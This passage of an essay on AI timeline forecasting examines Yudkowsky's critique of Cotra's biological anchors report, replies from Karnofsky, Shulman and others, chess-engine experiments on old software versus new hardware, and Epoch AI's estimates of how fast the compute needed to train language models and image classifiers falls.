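| Backtest | Years between methods | Yudkowsky's multiple | Halving every 3 years | Halving every 2 years | Halving every 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
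| GPT-2 without Transformers | 2 | 2 | 1.6 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Professional Go with 2006 methods | 10 | 8 to 16 | 10 | 32 | 180 |
| Results of 2021 with 2006 methods | 15 | 50 | 32 | 180 | 2,400 |

Yudkowsky's multiples fit the rate he attributes to OpenPhil. A multiple of fifty over fifteen years means the compute required halves 5.6 times, or once every 2.7 years. Cotra gave half of her anchors a two-year halving time, which would make the multiple 180 over the same fifteen years.

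Yudkowsky thinks a bigger multiple would not have helped, because of the state of the field in 2006. Geoffrey Hinton and Ruslan Salakhutdinov were only beginning to show how to train a network more than a few layers deep. In deeper networks, the signal used to adjust each layer tended to fade or grow far too large as it passed back through the others. The Netflix Prize, a million-dollar contest to predict how people would rate films, began that October. The winning entry in 2007 averaged the predictions of 107 models from about half a dozen families. With fifty times the compute, the contestants could have averaged more models. Yudkowsky says nobody then had a standard way to get better results by putting much more compute into a single model, the approach that seems obvious today.

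Yudkowsky's tests are thought experiments, and different outcomes would support different claims. Suppose somebody matched GPT-2 with an older network and needed ten times the compute. Over two years, that is a halving about every seven months, much faster than Cotra assumed but still a rate she could have entered in her model. The test would rule out a single halving time only if the older network failed at every scale or needed a multiple that kept growing with the target. Neither outcome would be evidence about R0, because both concern results that some program has already achieved.

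The phrase "2006 levels of technology" is also ambiguous. It could mean the programs that existed that year, run on a bigger computer, or what a good team could have built from that year's ideas with unlimited hardware and a few years to work. Cotra's definition requires the second reading, and she replied in the comments that she thought a good team could have passed both tests with more compute.

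### Can a worthless estimate be too high?

Yudkowsky argues both that Cotra's estimate carries almost no information about AGI and that it is predictably too late. Towards the end of the dialogue, the OpenPhil character points out that these claims are hard to reconcile. If training a giant network would work at roughly the cost Cotra estimated, her estimate is informative, because it sets a soft upper limit on the date and better methods can only make AGI arrive sooner. If training a giant network might not work, AGI could need more compute than she allows, and nobody can tell in advance whether her date is too late or too early.

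Eliezer concedes that "there's some justice to that" and restates his view. He thinks biological estimates are a trick that never works and reveal very little about when AGI will arrive. Separately, he thinks from his own model of the world that Cotra's dates are too late.

The restated view is consistent, because other evidence can show that an estimate is too high even if the method behind it is uninformative. But readers have to take Yudkowsky's timeline on trust, whereas they can change Cotra's inputs and see how her date changes. He gives no distribution, says he has not tried to produce a median, and considers it harmful to name particular years. He acknowledges only that his behaviour seems to imply a median well before 2050.

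Yudkowsky does have a general reason to expect AGI early, which is that knowledge accumulates and is rarely lost, so the most efficient known way to build a mind needs less and less compute. This shows that the compute requirement falls from its current level, whatever that is, which Cotra had already assumed. To conclude that her date is too late, one also has to believe that the requirement will fall faster than she allowed and that her starting figure isn't much too low. Yudkowsky cannot rely on the starting figure, because he suspects that her brain-sized network would not work at all.

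The OpenPhil character objects that the same reasoning would have failed in 1988. Someone with Yudkowsky's outlook would have told Moravec that engineers would find a method that needed less compute than the brain, so AGI would come before 2010, which would have made the forecast worse. Yudkowsky gives this objection some weight, and recalls spray-painting "Singularity 2005" on a T-shirt in his youth. He now thinks that Moravec's estimate was irrelevant, and that the right answer in 1988 was "I don't know". Astral Codex Ten found the objection strong, because Moravec had expected AI too soon, partly by leaving out training, and the next change of method might again need more compute than anyone expects.

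Yudkowsky also argues for an earlier date, though he describes this argument as merely a clever way to improve the answers of people who insist on using biology. In 1960, someone with an unlimited computer but little understanding of minds might have had to rerun evolution to produce AGI, which would take 10^43 operations. Gradient descent reduces the computation needed for the search by about ten orders of magnitude. A single brain's computation over a lifetime, which Cotra put at 10^24 FLOP, is about nine orders of magnitude lower still. He expects researchers to keep moving toward that lower figure. Kokotajlo objected that Cotra's framework already worked this way, with the two biological extremes and several estimates in between. Yudkowsky declined to guess how fast researchers would move, because those inside the laboratories may know things that outsiders don't.

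A second invented character, Humbali, argues that Yudkowsky should at least move towards 2050 in case he is wrong. Humbali thinks that people who are unsure of their forecast should spread the probability over more years, which makes the median later. Eliezer asks about somebody whose median is 50,000 years away. That distribution is extremely spread out, yet it implies about 99% confidence that AGI will not arrive in the next thousand years, which even Humbali finds overconfident. Doubting one forecast is not a reason to adopt any particular alternative. Yudkowsky would have to move towards Cotra's date only if her estimate were evidence, which he denies.

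### Mixture-of-experts and the limits of GPT

The essay also makes two predictions about particular techniques, both of which turned out wrong. One concerns mixture-of-experts models, which Yudkowsky describes as smaller networks that researchers train in pieces and then combine. He used them as an example of an advance that could make training cheaper, but did not expect them to succeed. He wrote that he would have avoided drawing attention to them if he had thought them promising.

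In current versions, each layer contains many small subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each piece of text to a few of them. The model can therefore have an enormous number of parameters while using only a small fraction of them at a time. In *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison*, Sebastian Raschka names this design as one of the two major components of DeepSeek V3, a Chinese language model. Elsewhere, Raschka calls it arguably the trick that defined the recent wave of leading open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. According to ByteByteGo's *How Open-Weight Models Changed the AI Landscape*, every major open-weight language model at the frontier in 2025 and 2026 uses it.

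The failure of this prediction supports Yudkowsky's wider argument, because he had said that some such technique would succeed even if this one didn't. It also shows that a new method can do more than speed up the old one. Cotra's parameter count relied on the ratio of computation to size in the networks of 2020. Mixture-of-experts models have far more parameters for the same computation, so that ratio doesn't apply to them. But they are still Transformers trained by gradient descent. Yudkowsky classed improvements of this kind as small shifts within deep learning, which would disrupt Cotra's calculation only if they cut the computation needed by more than half in two years.

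He also mostly suspected that the exact GPT design would level off not far beyond GPT-3, the largest GPT model at the time, if somebody scaled it up to Cotra's brain-sized network and trained it with then-current techniques. He guessed that it would behave the way a GPT-4 might, "but not much better". However, *How I'm thinking about GPT-N* reports that he privately said a future GPT plus "a few other things" could threaten human existence.

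OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023. Later that month, in episode #368 of his podcast, Lex Fridman asked Yudkowsky whether his intuition had been wrong, and Yudkowsky said yes. GPT-4 had already gone further than he had expected Transformers to get by adding layers. Nobody has trained the brain-sized network he described, so the exact prediction remains untested, but he had expected the trouble to start much earlier.

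His doubt about the GPT design was one of his main reasons for rejecting Cotra's starting figure, so this error weakens his case against it, but it does not make her date more plausible. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 retrospective concluded that there had not yet been a change of method as large as Yudkowsky described. The largest change it identified was test-time compute, which lets a model do more computation before it answers. The retrospective still judged him basically right to expect AGI before 2050, because he had reasoned that either deep learning would pay off quickly, which it said had happened, or researchers would find something better during the long wait.

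## Winter 2021–22: The replies and a test on chess engines

Holden Karnofsky, who ran Open Philanthropy at the time, replied to Yudkowsky soon after the essay appeared. He thought most of the essay attacked an assumption that Cotra had not made. Yudkowsky's OpenPhil character assumes that the builders of AGI will train a huge neural network by gradient descent, but Cotra had written that her median could still be useful if they used an entirely different method.

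### A latest date, if the method works

Karnofsky thought Cotra's report was better at bounding the date than at pinpointing it. A method needing less compute than the brain-sized network could only bring TAI sooner, so the change of method that Yudkowsky expects would not invalidate the bound. Karnofsky's own forecast was about 2060, rather than the report's median, and he knew several people who had drawn on the same analysis and expected TAI within fifteen years.

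The bound holds only if the expensive approach would work. Yudkowsky had called that assumption tentative and probably false, and Karnofsky called a slightly modified version of it "tentative and probably true". Karnofsky considered something close to the GPT design a strong contender, given decades of further work on methods and training environments, though he did not expect the exact design to be enough. He also doubted that a new paradigm would dominate by 2040. Deep learning had produced most of AI's breakthroughs for nearly a decade, and he suspected the field had changed methods more often before 2012 because it was making less progress.

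A little arithmetic shows how much of the bound survives this doubt. Let p be the probability that the expensive route works at roughly the cost Cotra describes, and F(T) her probability that a project can afford it by year T. If somebody goes ahead with the training run once it is affordable, then

P(TAI by T) ≥ p · F(T)

Cotra's values of F are 47% for 2050 and 78% for 2100. For someone who thinks the route is as likely as not to fail at every scale, these halve to about 24% and 39%. Other methods might still produce TAI, but the calculation doesn't estimate when. For the bound to guarantee a median before 2100, p must be at least 0.5/0.78, or 64%. It could be that high if the claim is "probably true", but not if it is "probably false".

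Karnofsky therefore has a good answer to the claim that better methods will overtake the forecast. He and Yudkowsky judged differently whether the starting figure means anything. Karnofsky accepted that there was room for disagreement and noted that most of the essay was about other things.

He also answered the comparison with the brain's 20 watts. According to Astral Codex Ten, he would have been interested in a forecast based on power consumption if AI had steadily improved as it used more power, shown insect-like abilities at about an insect's power consumption, and begun to manage vision and speech as its consumption approached the brain's. He thought computation had properties like these. That is a reason to prefer FLOP to watts, but FLOP could track progress well without showing how many FLOP AGI will need.

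### Does knowledge follow hardware?

Carl Shulman, an independent researcher with links to Open Philanthropy and MIRI, wrote the highest-rated comment under Yudkowsky's essay. He argued that forecasters should focus mostly on compute because it has changed the most. The compute that AI researchers use had grown by many orders of magnitude, while research labour had grown by only a few.

Shulman also thought that much software progress is a consequence of better hardware. More compute lets researchers run more experiments and makes it worthwhile to use methods that would have been useless on a small machine. This is the most direct reply to Yudkowsky's claim that nobody can chart the growth of knowledge. If knowledge largely follows compute, a forecaster can roughly estimate K(t) from A(t), which anyone can chart.

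He concluded from this that a forecaster who doesn't know how much compute AGI needs can spread the probability fairly evenly over the orders of magnitude between today's largest projects and an amount that would surely be enough. Years in which compute grows quickly then get more of the probability. In Cotra's projection, available compute grows about twice as fast before spending reaches its limit as afterwards, so each year before that point would get about twice as much probability as each year after it.

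Kosoy objected that slow growth in labour does not mean slow growth in knowledge. The number of researchers affects how fast algorithms improve, so a field with a constant staff still knows more every year. Shulman agreed that if compute and labour had always risen together, history alone could not show which mattered more. He pointed to other evidence, including experiments that pair old software with new hardware and studies by the economist Neil Thompson, and thought it tended to show that hardware contributed more.

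Thompson and colleagues published further results the following summer in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), which attributes between 49% and 94% of the improvement in fields such as chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction to computing power. Performance in these fields improved linearly only when compute grew exponentially. The result supports Shulman, but compute's share of past improvement does not establish how well an old program would perform on a new machine, which Kosoy asked next.

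She asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the classic way to search a game's possible moves while skipping hopeless branches, could match AlphaGo with any reasonable amount of extra compute. She also asked whether support vector machines, a popular kind of classifier before deep learning, could match the best image recognition with the same training data, and whether a chatbot like ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows hand-written rules, could ever compete with GPT-3. ELIZA is the clearest case because it has no use for extra compute, so no multiple of its compute would make it equal to GPT-3.

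Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, replied that every algorithm has a range of compute within which more compute makes it better, and that returns diminish steeply beyond it. A new algorithm may be only modestly better within the old one's range. At small scales, for instance, AlphaGo's method might improve on alpha-beta pruning by no more than a factor of ten, though Xu said he had no idea whether that figure was true. New algorithms use compute more efficiently, but they also have a much larger range. He counted the gains from the larger range mostly as hardware progress, because the new algorithm lets extra compute keep improving performance as it did before.

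One could also credit those gains to the algorithm, since the extra compute would have been wasted without it. Both ways of counting fit the past equally well, but the choice matters for a forecast, because Xu's version works only if researchers find the next algorithm by the time they have exhausted the range of the current one. Kosoy similarly understood him to mean that researchers find the best algorithm for a given amount of compute soon after they get that compute, and that performance rises smoothly with compute even as the algorithms change. She found the smoothness suspicious and asked why one relation should hold across very different algorithms.

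She also noticed that Xu's view supports some of Cotra's anchors better than others. If researchers always have nearly the best algorithm for their compute, they should match a biological process once they have as much compute as it used, or sooner if evolution's algorithm was poor. That might justify the lifetime and evolution anchors as upper bounds, although they give very different dates. But it does not justify the three horizon anchors, which rest on the assumption that a 2020 network keeps improving until it is the size of a brain. On Xu's account, scaling up such a network might stop being useful long before that, and its successor might need a quite different amount of compute.

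Xu replied that a forecaster could still chart how much 2020 compute each later unit of compute is worth, as long as the ratio rises steadily. He said the main difficulty was estimating the original requirement, and that this estimate might be as wrong as one in 1950s watts. He defended the halving time but conceded much of Yudkowsky's point about the starting figure.

### Old programs on new computers

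Chess engines offer a way to test this because they have a long history and Elo ratings measure their strength on a single scale. A player with a 100-point lead should score about 64% against an opponent, and one with a 400-point lead about 91%. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI*, the Swedish Chess Computer Association rates engines by playing them against one another on standard hardware.

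In July 2021, some months before Yudkowsky's essay, Christiano posted *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers*, a request that offered prizes of $1,000 to $10,000 for a suitable experiment. The request grew out of a discussion with Shulman. Christiano proposed two matches between an old engine and a new one. The first gives the old engine a computer from its own time and reduces the new engine's compute until they are equal. The second gives the new engine a modern computer and increases the old engine's compute until it catches up. If better software divided the compute required by a fixed number, the ratio of the old engine's compute to the new engine's would equal that number in both matches.

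A contributor called Hippke had already tried something like the first match. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, Hippke estimated that Stockfish, a leading modern engine, could have played at world champion Garry Kasparov's level on a desktop computer from 1994. IBM needed the supercomputer Deep Blue to beat him in 1997. Hippke put the software gain at about two orders of magnitude of compute, or ten years.

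Hippke repeated the work in 2021 with Stockfish 8, an engine from 2016. The engine played against copies of itself whose time was repeatedly halved, which gave a rating for each amount of compute. Hippke then matched these amounts to computers from different years. The engine examined about 71 million positions per second on a 2021 desktop processor, 127,000 on a 1999 Pentium III and 6,200 on a 1995 Pentium.

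From these results Christiano compared Stockfish 8 with Fritz, which won the World Computer Chess Championship in 1995. With modern software, a team could have won that championship using about 50 times less compute than Fritz. With modern hardware, it could have won while spending far less than a thousandth as much on compute. The software gain means that the compute needed halved 5.6 times in 21 years, or once every 3.7 years, which is a little slower than the slowest rate Cotra assumed for any anchor. Hardware contributed at least ten doublings over the same period.

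Christiano thought software mattered far more for the level of play that engines had reached by 2015, because nobody could scale the old programs up that far. Hippke ran into the same problem in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*. Fritz's early versions did not work with modern testing software, so Hippke chose Rebel 6.0, from another of the strongest engine families of the time. Stockfish won all 1,000 games against Rebel, so there was no way to tell how much better it was, let alone how much extra compute Rebel would have needed to match it.

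Hippke got a usable number only from engines that were closer in age. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed 32 times as much compute to match Stockfish 13, from 2021. Over the same period, a good desktop computer became about eight times faster. If the multiple of 32 also holds on the faster machine, Stockfish 3 would have needed 256 times the compute of a 2013 computer to play as well as Stockfish 13 on a 2021 computer. That is eight doublings, five from software and three from hardware. Hippke attributed 50% to 70% of the improvement in rating points to algorithms.

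Five halvings in eight years is one every 1.6 years, more than twice as fast as in the comparison with Fritz. Some of the difference may be real, since the periods hardly overlap and software may have improved faster after 2013. Hippke also tested only very fast games, of 30 seconds or less. But Christiano asked how little compute new software needed to reach an old standard of play, while Hippke asked how much old software needed to reach a new one.

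### Why the target changes the answer

Each doubling of compute helps a chess engine less than the one before. Hippke's chart also included an experiment with Houdini 3, an engine from 2013:

| Positions examined per move | Rating points gained by the doubling |
|---|---|
| 2,000 to 4,000 | 303 |
| 16,000 to 32,000 | 208 |
| 128,000 to 256,000 | 136 |
| 1 million to 2 million | 93 |
| 2 million to 4 million | 79 |

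An invented example shows how this affects a halving time. Suppose an old engine gains 100 points from its first doubling of compute, and each later doubling adds 10% less than the one before. Its total gain can never exceed 1,000 points, however much compute it gets. Suppose also that a new engine is 200 points stronger at every level of compute.

| Target above the old engine's starting level | Doublings the new engine needs | Doublings the old engine needs | Compute saved by new software |
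|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 0 | 2.1 | 4 times |
| 800 points | 8.7 | 15.3 | about 100 times |
| 1,100 points | 21.9 | cannot reach it | no finite multiple |

The software improvement is the same in every row, but it is equivalent to a fourfold increase in compute at the lowest target and a hundredfold increase at the middle one. If the two engines were ten years apart, the halving time would be about five years at the lowest target and a year and a half at the middle one, and there would be no halving time at the highest.

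Real engines may not have a hard ceiling like this. In the late 1970s, Ken Thompson played versions of his chess program Belle against each other at different search depths and found that searching deeper helped less at higher ratings. Gwern suspected that Thompson had stopped too early and that Belle would have kept improving with more compute. An engine that improves very slowly can still reach a distant target in theory, but it might need an impractically large multiple of its original compute.

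The commenter Charlie Steiner turned Hippke's chart into a rough formula, ignoring all constants:

rating = log(log(compute)) + t

Here t is time, which stands for steady software progress. If compute grows exponentially, log(compute) is proportional to t, and the rating rises at a rate of 1/t + 1. The hardware term, 1/t, shrinks over time, while the software term stays constant at 1. By this formula, hardware dominated the early history of computer chess and software dominates later. Steiner warned that other problems might behave differently.

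The chess evidence for Shulman's claim that software mostly adapts to new hardware is mixed. Hippke found that neural-network engines lose more strength on slow computers than classical engines do, as one would expect if their designers had fast computers in mind. But Steiner pointed out that modern Stockfish beats historical engines even with equal resources, except on computers too old to have the memory to load it. Adaptation to new hardware can't explain why Stockfish wins on the machines the old engines ran on.

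Hippke's experiments also differ from Cotra's forecast because they count the compute an engine uses during a game, while her forecast estimates the compute needed for training. Christiano chose Stockfish 8 partly because later versions use neural networks, which would have mixed training compute with compute used in play. The chess multiples therefore do not estimate Cotra's halving time, but they show that a single halving time can fail to describe progress even within one narrow task. As a target, AGI is more like the match that Rebel lost than the championship that Fritz won, because no existing program has reached it.

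### Cotra and Kokotajlo on the backtests

Cotra answered Yudkowsky's backtests on GPT-2 and Go by adding detail to her definition of technical difficulty. It assumes a good team of researchers, about the size of AlphaGo's, with unlimited money, even ten quadrillion dollars, to spend on data, unskilled labour and compute at that year's price. She admitted the definition was convoluted but said it was the best she could do after about ten hours of thought.

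By that standard, she thought matching GPT a couple of years earlier would have taken somewhat more compute, and matching AlphaGo several years earlier would have taken significantly more. She was not sure of the exact ratios.

Her definition makes the backtests easier to pass than Hippke's kind of experiment, which runs the old program unchanged. A team that started in 2006 and took five years would finish in 2011, only a year before AlexNet, and would have had far better hardware than anyone else. It might well have discovered that deep networks work, much as Shulman's argument would predict. Nobody can check this, because an experimenter can run Rebel on a new computer but cannot find out what its programmers would have invented with a quadrillion dollars.

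Kokotajlo guessed that Cotra would also defend the halving time as an average over many tasks, including some where progress had been much faster. Even an accurate average could be wrong for AGI.

Averaging over time also leaves a lot of uncertainty. Kokotajlo thought that really important ideas, or accumulations of them, came along about once a decade. If they arrive at random at that rate, thirty years bring three on average, but there is about a one in five chance of no more than one and nearly the same chance of five or more. If each idea cuts the compute required a hundredfold, the requirement falls by at most two orders of magnitude in the first case and by at least ten in the second.

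Kokotajlo saw these as reasons to adjust Cotra's model rather than discard it. A forecaster could replace her anchors with their own estimate and add a probability of a paradigm shift or a limit on the available data. He wanted some distribution over dates because people need one for practical decisions, such as whether to go to graduate school. He also thought the medium-horizon anchor was already a soft upper bound. He reasoned that if the methods of 2020 had an even chance of working, the much better methods he expected by 2040 should have a chance well above half.

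### Scott Alexander's assessment

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, reviewed the exchange in 2022. He explained Yudkowsky's objection with an imaginary Victorian scientist who notices that the moon travels through space and concludes that ships will too, once they are as big as the moon. The largest ship of 1858 was about 200 metres long. If length doubles every 18 years, ships reach the size of the moon in 2052, which is also Cotra's median. Alexander admitted he had fudged the numbers to get that date.

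He then gave a possible defence of Cotra. In principle, a computer could play perfect Go by searching every possible game, so a clever Go program only does more efficiently what was already possible. New paradigms would then count as algorithmic progress, which she had included. But the Victorian could similarly argue that a rocket is just a more efficient version of a very long ship, stood on its end for people to climb into space. An efficiency ratio is of little use when one of the two methods can't work at any practical scale, as with the old chess engines.

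Alexander also put his own inputs into Cotra's spreadsheet. He gave the lifetime anchor more weight, cut the spending limit to 0.1% of national output, and assumed slower economic growth and slower falls in hardware prices. He also assumed the compute required would halve every year and a half, close to the rate Hernandez and Brown had measured. The median moved from 2052 to about 2065. A shorter halving time alone would have made the date earlier, so his more pessimistic assumptions about money and hardware must have outweighed it.

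He found two of Yudkowsky's arguments persuasive: that biology is a poor guide, and that unpredictable paradigm shifts are more realistic than gradual progress. But Christiano's comparisons of natural and human technology made the anchors seem less mystical to him, and he was impressed by Shulman's idea that a new paradigm will appear once the compute for it is available. Hippke's chess results suggest that software can lag far behind hardware, since desktop computers were powerful enough to play at Kasparov's level about ten years before the software was good enough.

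Alexander thought the report deserved an update of more than "literally zero", but he hardly changed his mind. Cotra's date in the 2050s fell between the 2040s date he took from the forecasting site Metaculus and the 2060s date he took from a survey of AI experts. He also found it hard to move towards Yudkowsky's view, which he called a black box with "EARLY" scrawled on it. He doubted that the choice mattered much in practice, since funders were eager to pay for promising alignment research whether it would take five years or thirty.

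## 2022 to 2024: Measuring the fall in training compute

To find out how much training compute an old neural network would need to match a new one, researchers have to train the old network again, ideally at several sizes. This is harder than running a chess engine from 2013 on a modern processor, which anyone with the files can do. Retraining is expensive, and papers often leave out necessary details such as the number of parameters. Hernandez and Brown had made this measurement only for image classifiers and a single, easy target.

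Without retraining any models, researchers at Epoch AI estimated how much compute each year's better methods saved. They fitted a formula to the scores that papers had already published for hundreds of models. Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) first did this for image classifiers in *Algorithmic progress in computer vision*. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) then did it in *Algorithmic progress in language models* for text, where the formula is easier to follow.

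### Adding the date to a scaling law

The starting point is a scaling law that Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, often called the Chinchilla law after a model they trained:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text. Before each token (a word or piece of a word), the model assigns a probability to every possible token. The loss is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability it assigned to the token that came next. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited N and D, because text can't be predicted perfectly. A, B, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data.

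Nothing in this formula depends on when somebody trained the model. To include better methods, Ho and colleagues replaced N and D with effective values that grow with the publication date:

N_eff = N · e^(g_N · (Y − Y0))

D_eff = D · e^(g_D · (Y − Y0))

Y is the date of publication, Y0 is a base year, and g_N and g_D are yearly growth rates. If g_D is 0.7, for example, a model benefits about as much from its training data as a model from the year before would have benefited from twice as much data. The researcher estimates the two rates and the other constants together by choosing the values that bring the predicted losses closest to the published ones.

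Training a model takes about 6ND FLOP, so effective compute grows at the sum of the two rates. The halving time of the compute required is therefore

h = ln 2 / (g_N + g_D)

Researchers can estimate a rate this way without retraining any models, but they have to assume that better methods multiply N and D by factors that depend only on the date and grow at a constant rate.

### Image classifiers

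Erdil and Besiroglu analyzed 124 classifiers tested on ImageNet, the benchmark Hernandez and Brown had also used. They took at most three models from any paper and left out re-implementations of old models. Most papers did not report training compute, so they estimated it from the network's design, the number of training images and the number of passes through them.

Accuracy cannot rise above 100%, which calls for a different formula:

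P = σ(c) · σ(d)

P is the share of photographs the model labels correctly, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Both c and d rise with the year, and c also rises with the logarithm of training compute, while d rises with the logarithm of the number of training images. Since P is a product, a model with too little data stays inaccurate however much compute it gets.

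In the fitted formula, one year of better methods raised c by 0.159, while multiplying compute by 2.7 raised it by 0.154. A year of progress was worth slightly more than 2.7 times the compute, so the compute needed for a given level of performance halved in about eight months. When Erdil and Besiroglu refitted the formula to many random resamplings of their data, the halving time averaged nine months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 25 months. Better methods seemed to reduce the need for compute much more than the need for training images, and the estimated saving in images was small enough that the true saving could have been zero.

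Nine months is much shorter than the 16 that Hernandez and Brown had found, and Erdil and Besiroglu offered two reasons for the gap. The first is that an easy target makes progress look slow, as it had with the chess engines, but this can't explain the gap. Their formula does give shorter times for harder targets, from 7.7 months at 60% accuracy to less than one month at 88%. But Hernandez and Brown's target was the performance of AlexNet, which scored about 63%, and at that level the formula still gives less than eight months.

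Their other reason is that re-implementations of old models benefit from modern software libraries, which would hide some of the progress. This is not very convincing either, because both studies count operations, and a faster library mostly performs the same operations in less time. The two results may not conflict, since 16 months is well inside the interval of 4 to 25 months.

### Language models

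Ho and colleagues collected scores for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested another 25 models themselves. The scores were for three standard sets of text. WikiText-103 and WikiText-2 consist of Wikipedia articles, and Penn Treebank is an older set of newspaper text. The team had all the data the formula requires for 231 models, published between 2012 and 2023. Slightly fewer than half of these were Transformers, and most of the others were recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one token at a time.

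The papers report perplexity, which is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

The team tested 15 variants of its formula. Some allowed progress only in the use of data or only in the use of parameters, while others gave each set of text its own rate of progress or let the exponents α and β change. The team tried each variant with six strengths of a penalty against extreme values, which made about 90 specifications. To compare them, it removed one language model from the data, fitted each specification to the rest, predicted the missing model's loss, and repeated this for every model.

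The variant they chose has separate values of A and B for each set of text but shares the exponents and rates of progress. Its predictions accounted for about 91% of the variation in losses not used to fit it. Another variant predicted very slightly better but needed two more constants and gave three separate rates of progress. They also left out E, which they could not estimate precisely from the data. Including it changed the halving time only from 8.4 to 8.8 months.

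In the March 2024 version, the fitted constants imply that g_N is about 0.06 and g_D about 0.9. Their sum gives a halving time of 8.7 months, close to the median of 8.4 months that the team got from resampled data. Almost all the progress thus appears as better use of training data, the opposite of the result for image classifiers. But neither rate is reliable by itself, because when the team resampled the data, a higher value for one tended to come with a lower value for the other. The data therefore determine the sum much better than either rate.

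As a rough check, Ho and colleagues also looked for later models that matched the perplexity of a well-known older one with less compute. This gave halving times between 6 and 15 months, depending on which older model they chose.

### Why the published intervals differ

The paper's main estimate was about eight months in both the first version and the version for NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. The first version gave a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months, and the NeurIPS version gave a 90% interval of about 2 to 22 months. Lowering the confidence level makes an interval narrower, so something else must have widened it.

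| Version | What the estimate covers | Median | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | The preferred formula | 8.4 months | 4.5 to 14.3 (95%) |
| March 2024 | The ten best specifications | 7.8 months | 1.5 to 17.6 (95%) |
| NeurIPS 2024 | The preferred formula | 6.1 months | 3.3 to 11.3 (90%) |
| NeurIPS 2024 | All the variants compared | 7.5 months | 1.7 to 22.5 (90%) |

The March headline uses the first row, which takes the preferred formula as correct and counts only the uncertainty that comes from having limited data. The conference headline uses the last row, which also includes the uncertainty about which formula is correct. (The conference paper labels that last interval 95% in one passage and 90% in the abstract and an appendix, probably by mistake.)

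The wider interval is more useful to a forecaster, who doesn't know the correct formula either. But its fast end is hard to believe, because a halving every 1.7 months would cut the compute requirement by a factor of more than 100 each year. Ho and colleagues said they were sceptical of it too. The preferred formula's estimate also changed from 8.4 months to 6.1 between the two versions, which is a reason not to rely heavily on any single figure.

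### Yearly factors, and the rates Cotra assumed

A halving time of h months means that the compute required falls by a factor of 2^(12/h) each year.

| Rate | Halving time | Yearly factor | Factor over ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, fitted formula | 8 months | 2.8 | 33,000 |
| Image classifiers, fitted formula | 9 months | 2.5 | 10,000 |
| Image classifiers, retrained | 16 months | 1.7 | 180 |
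| Cotra's fastest anchors | 2 years | 1.4 | 32 |
| Near the average of Cotra's anchors | 2.5 years | 1.3 | 16 |
| Cotra's slowest anchor | 3.5 years | 1.2 | 7 |

After ten years, the cumulative factor in the first row is about 2,000 times the one in the fifth, although the yearly factors look fairly similar. Even the slow end of the wide interval, 22 months, is slightly faster than the fastest rate Cotra assumed for any anchor.

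This result supports Yudkowsky's claim that Cotra's halving times were too long, because language models are the kind of model that might become AGI. It also weakens one of Cotra's reasons for assuming slower progress, that her evidence came from narrow problems. Predicting text is a much broader task than labelling photographs, and progress on it was apparently no slower. But part of her argument still holds, because perplexity is a simple score that many researchers were trying to improve.

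The two formulas can't be used to test Yudkowsky's claim that progress comes in bursts. Both assume a constant rate, and would produce a smooth decline even if the real history consisted of two large jumps. Erdil and Besiroglu warned readers not to conclude that the pace had been constant, because their data included too few early models to tell.

Ho and colleagues looked for a change of pace by letting the rate shift once, at the start of a chosen year. Progress appeared much faster after the start of 2017, the year of the Transformer, but only marginally faster after any other year they tried. They estimated that the Transformer alone was equivalent to nearly two years of average progress. They also fitted the formula to the older designs alone, which would show whether requirements had fallen at the same pace without the Transformer. In the March version, the central estimate of the halving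 time was 8.8 months, but the interval ran from −31 to 35 months, where a negative value means that requirements were rising. The estimate is too noisy to show whether requirements fell steadily or in a single jump.

### Dividing the credit between compute and methods

Despite the short halving time, Ho and colleagues concluded that language models had improved more because of growth in compute than because of better methods. They supported this with two calculations.

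The simpler method compares growth factors. At the pooled median halving time of 7.5 months, the compute required halved 14.4 times from 2014 to 2023, a gain of about 22,000-fold. The paper estimates that physical training compute grew about a millionfold over the same period. Effective compute therefore grew about 22 billion-fold, and physical compute accounts for 58% of that growth on a logarithmic scale. The millionfold figure is loose, since the paper cites a doubling every six months, which gives only 260,000-fold growth over nine years, while a chart in the conference version shows 17 million-fold. But physical compute's share stays between 56% and 62% with any of these figures.

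The other calculation divides the gain in performance itself between compute and better methods. Each factor's contribution depends on what else has already changed, so there is no single obvious way to divide the credit. Suppose an old model scores 40, and would score 60 with more compute, 50 with better methods, and 80 with both. Compute adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, an average of 25. Better methods add 10 or 20 points, an average of 15. Compute then gets credit for 25 of the 40 points gained, or 62.5%. A factor's average contribution over every possible order is called its Shapley value, which economists use to divide the proceeds of joint work.

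By this method, larger models and datasets accounted for 60% to 95% of the improvement in text prediction, and better methods accounted for 5% to 40%. The split depends on the two models compared. Between a 2012 recurrent network and GPT-3, the conference version attributes 50% of the gain to more parameters, 26% to more data and 24% to better use of data. Between an early Transformer from 2018 and GPT-2 (2019), better methods account for only 5%. Erdil and Besiroglu had found a more even split for image classifiers, with better methods contributing 25% to 70% of the gain, and a larger share in the earlier years.

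The share for methods was small because training compute grew even faster than methods improved. Developers were doubling training compute twice a year, while the compute requirement halved 1.5 times a year, or once every eight months. Cotra projected that available compute would grow by only 0.9 doublings a year after 2025. If the requirement kept halving at the same rate, better methods would then account for more than 60% of the yearly narrowing of the gap between available and required compute.

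### Bigger models and better methods arrive together

Newer models tend to be bigger, which makes it hard to separate the effect of size from the effect of better methods. Suppose the loss falls by 10% a year while compute doubles twice a year. If each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 3%, compute explains 6 percentage points of the fall and better methods explain the other 4. Better methods then halve the compute needed to reach a given loss every nine months. If each doubling lowers the loss by 4%, compute explains 8 points and methods only 2, and the halving time becomes two years. Changing the effect of a doubling by one percentage point is therefore enough to move the halving time from the one Ho and colleagues measured to the one Cotra assumed.

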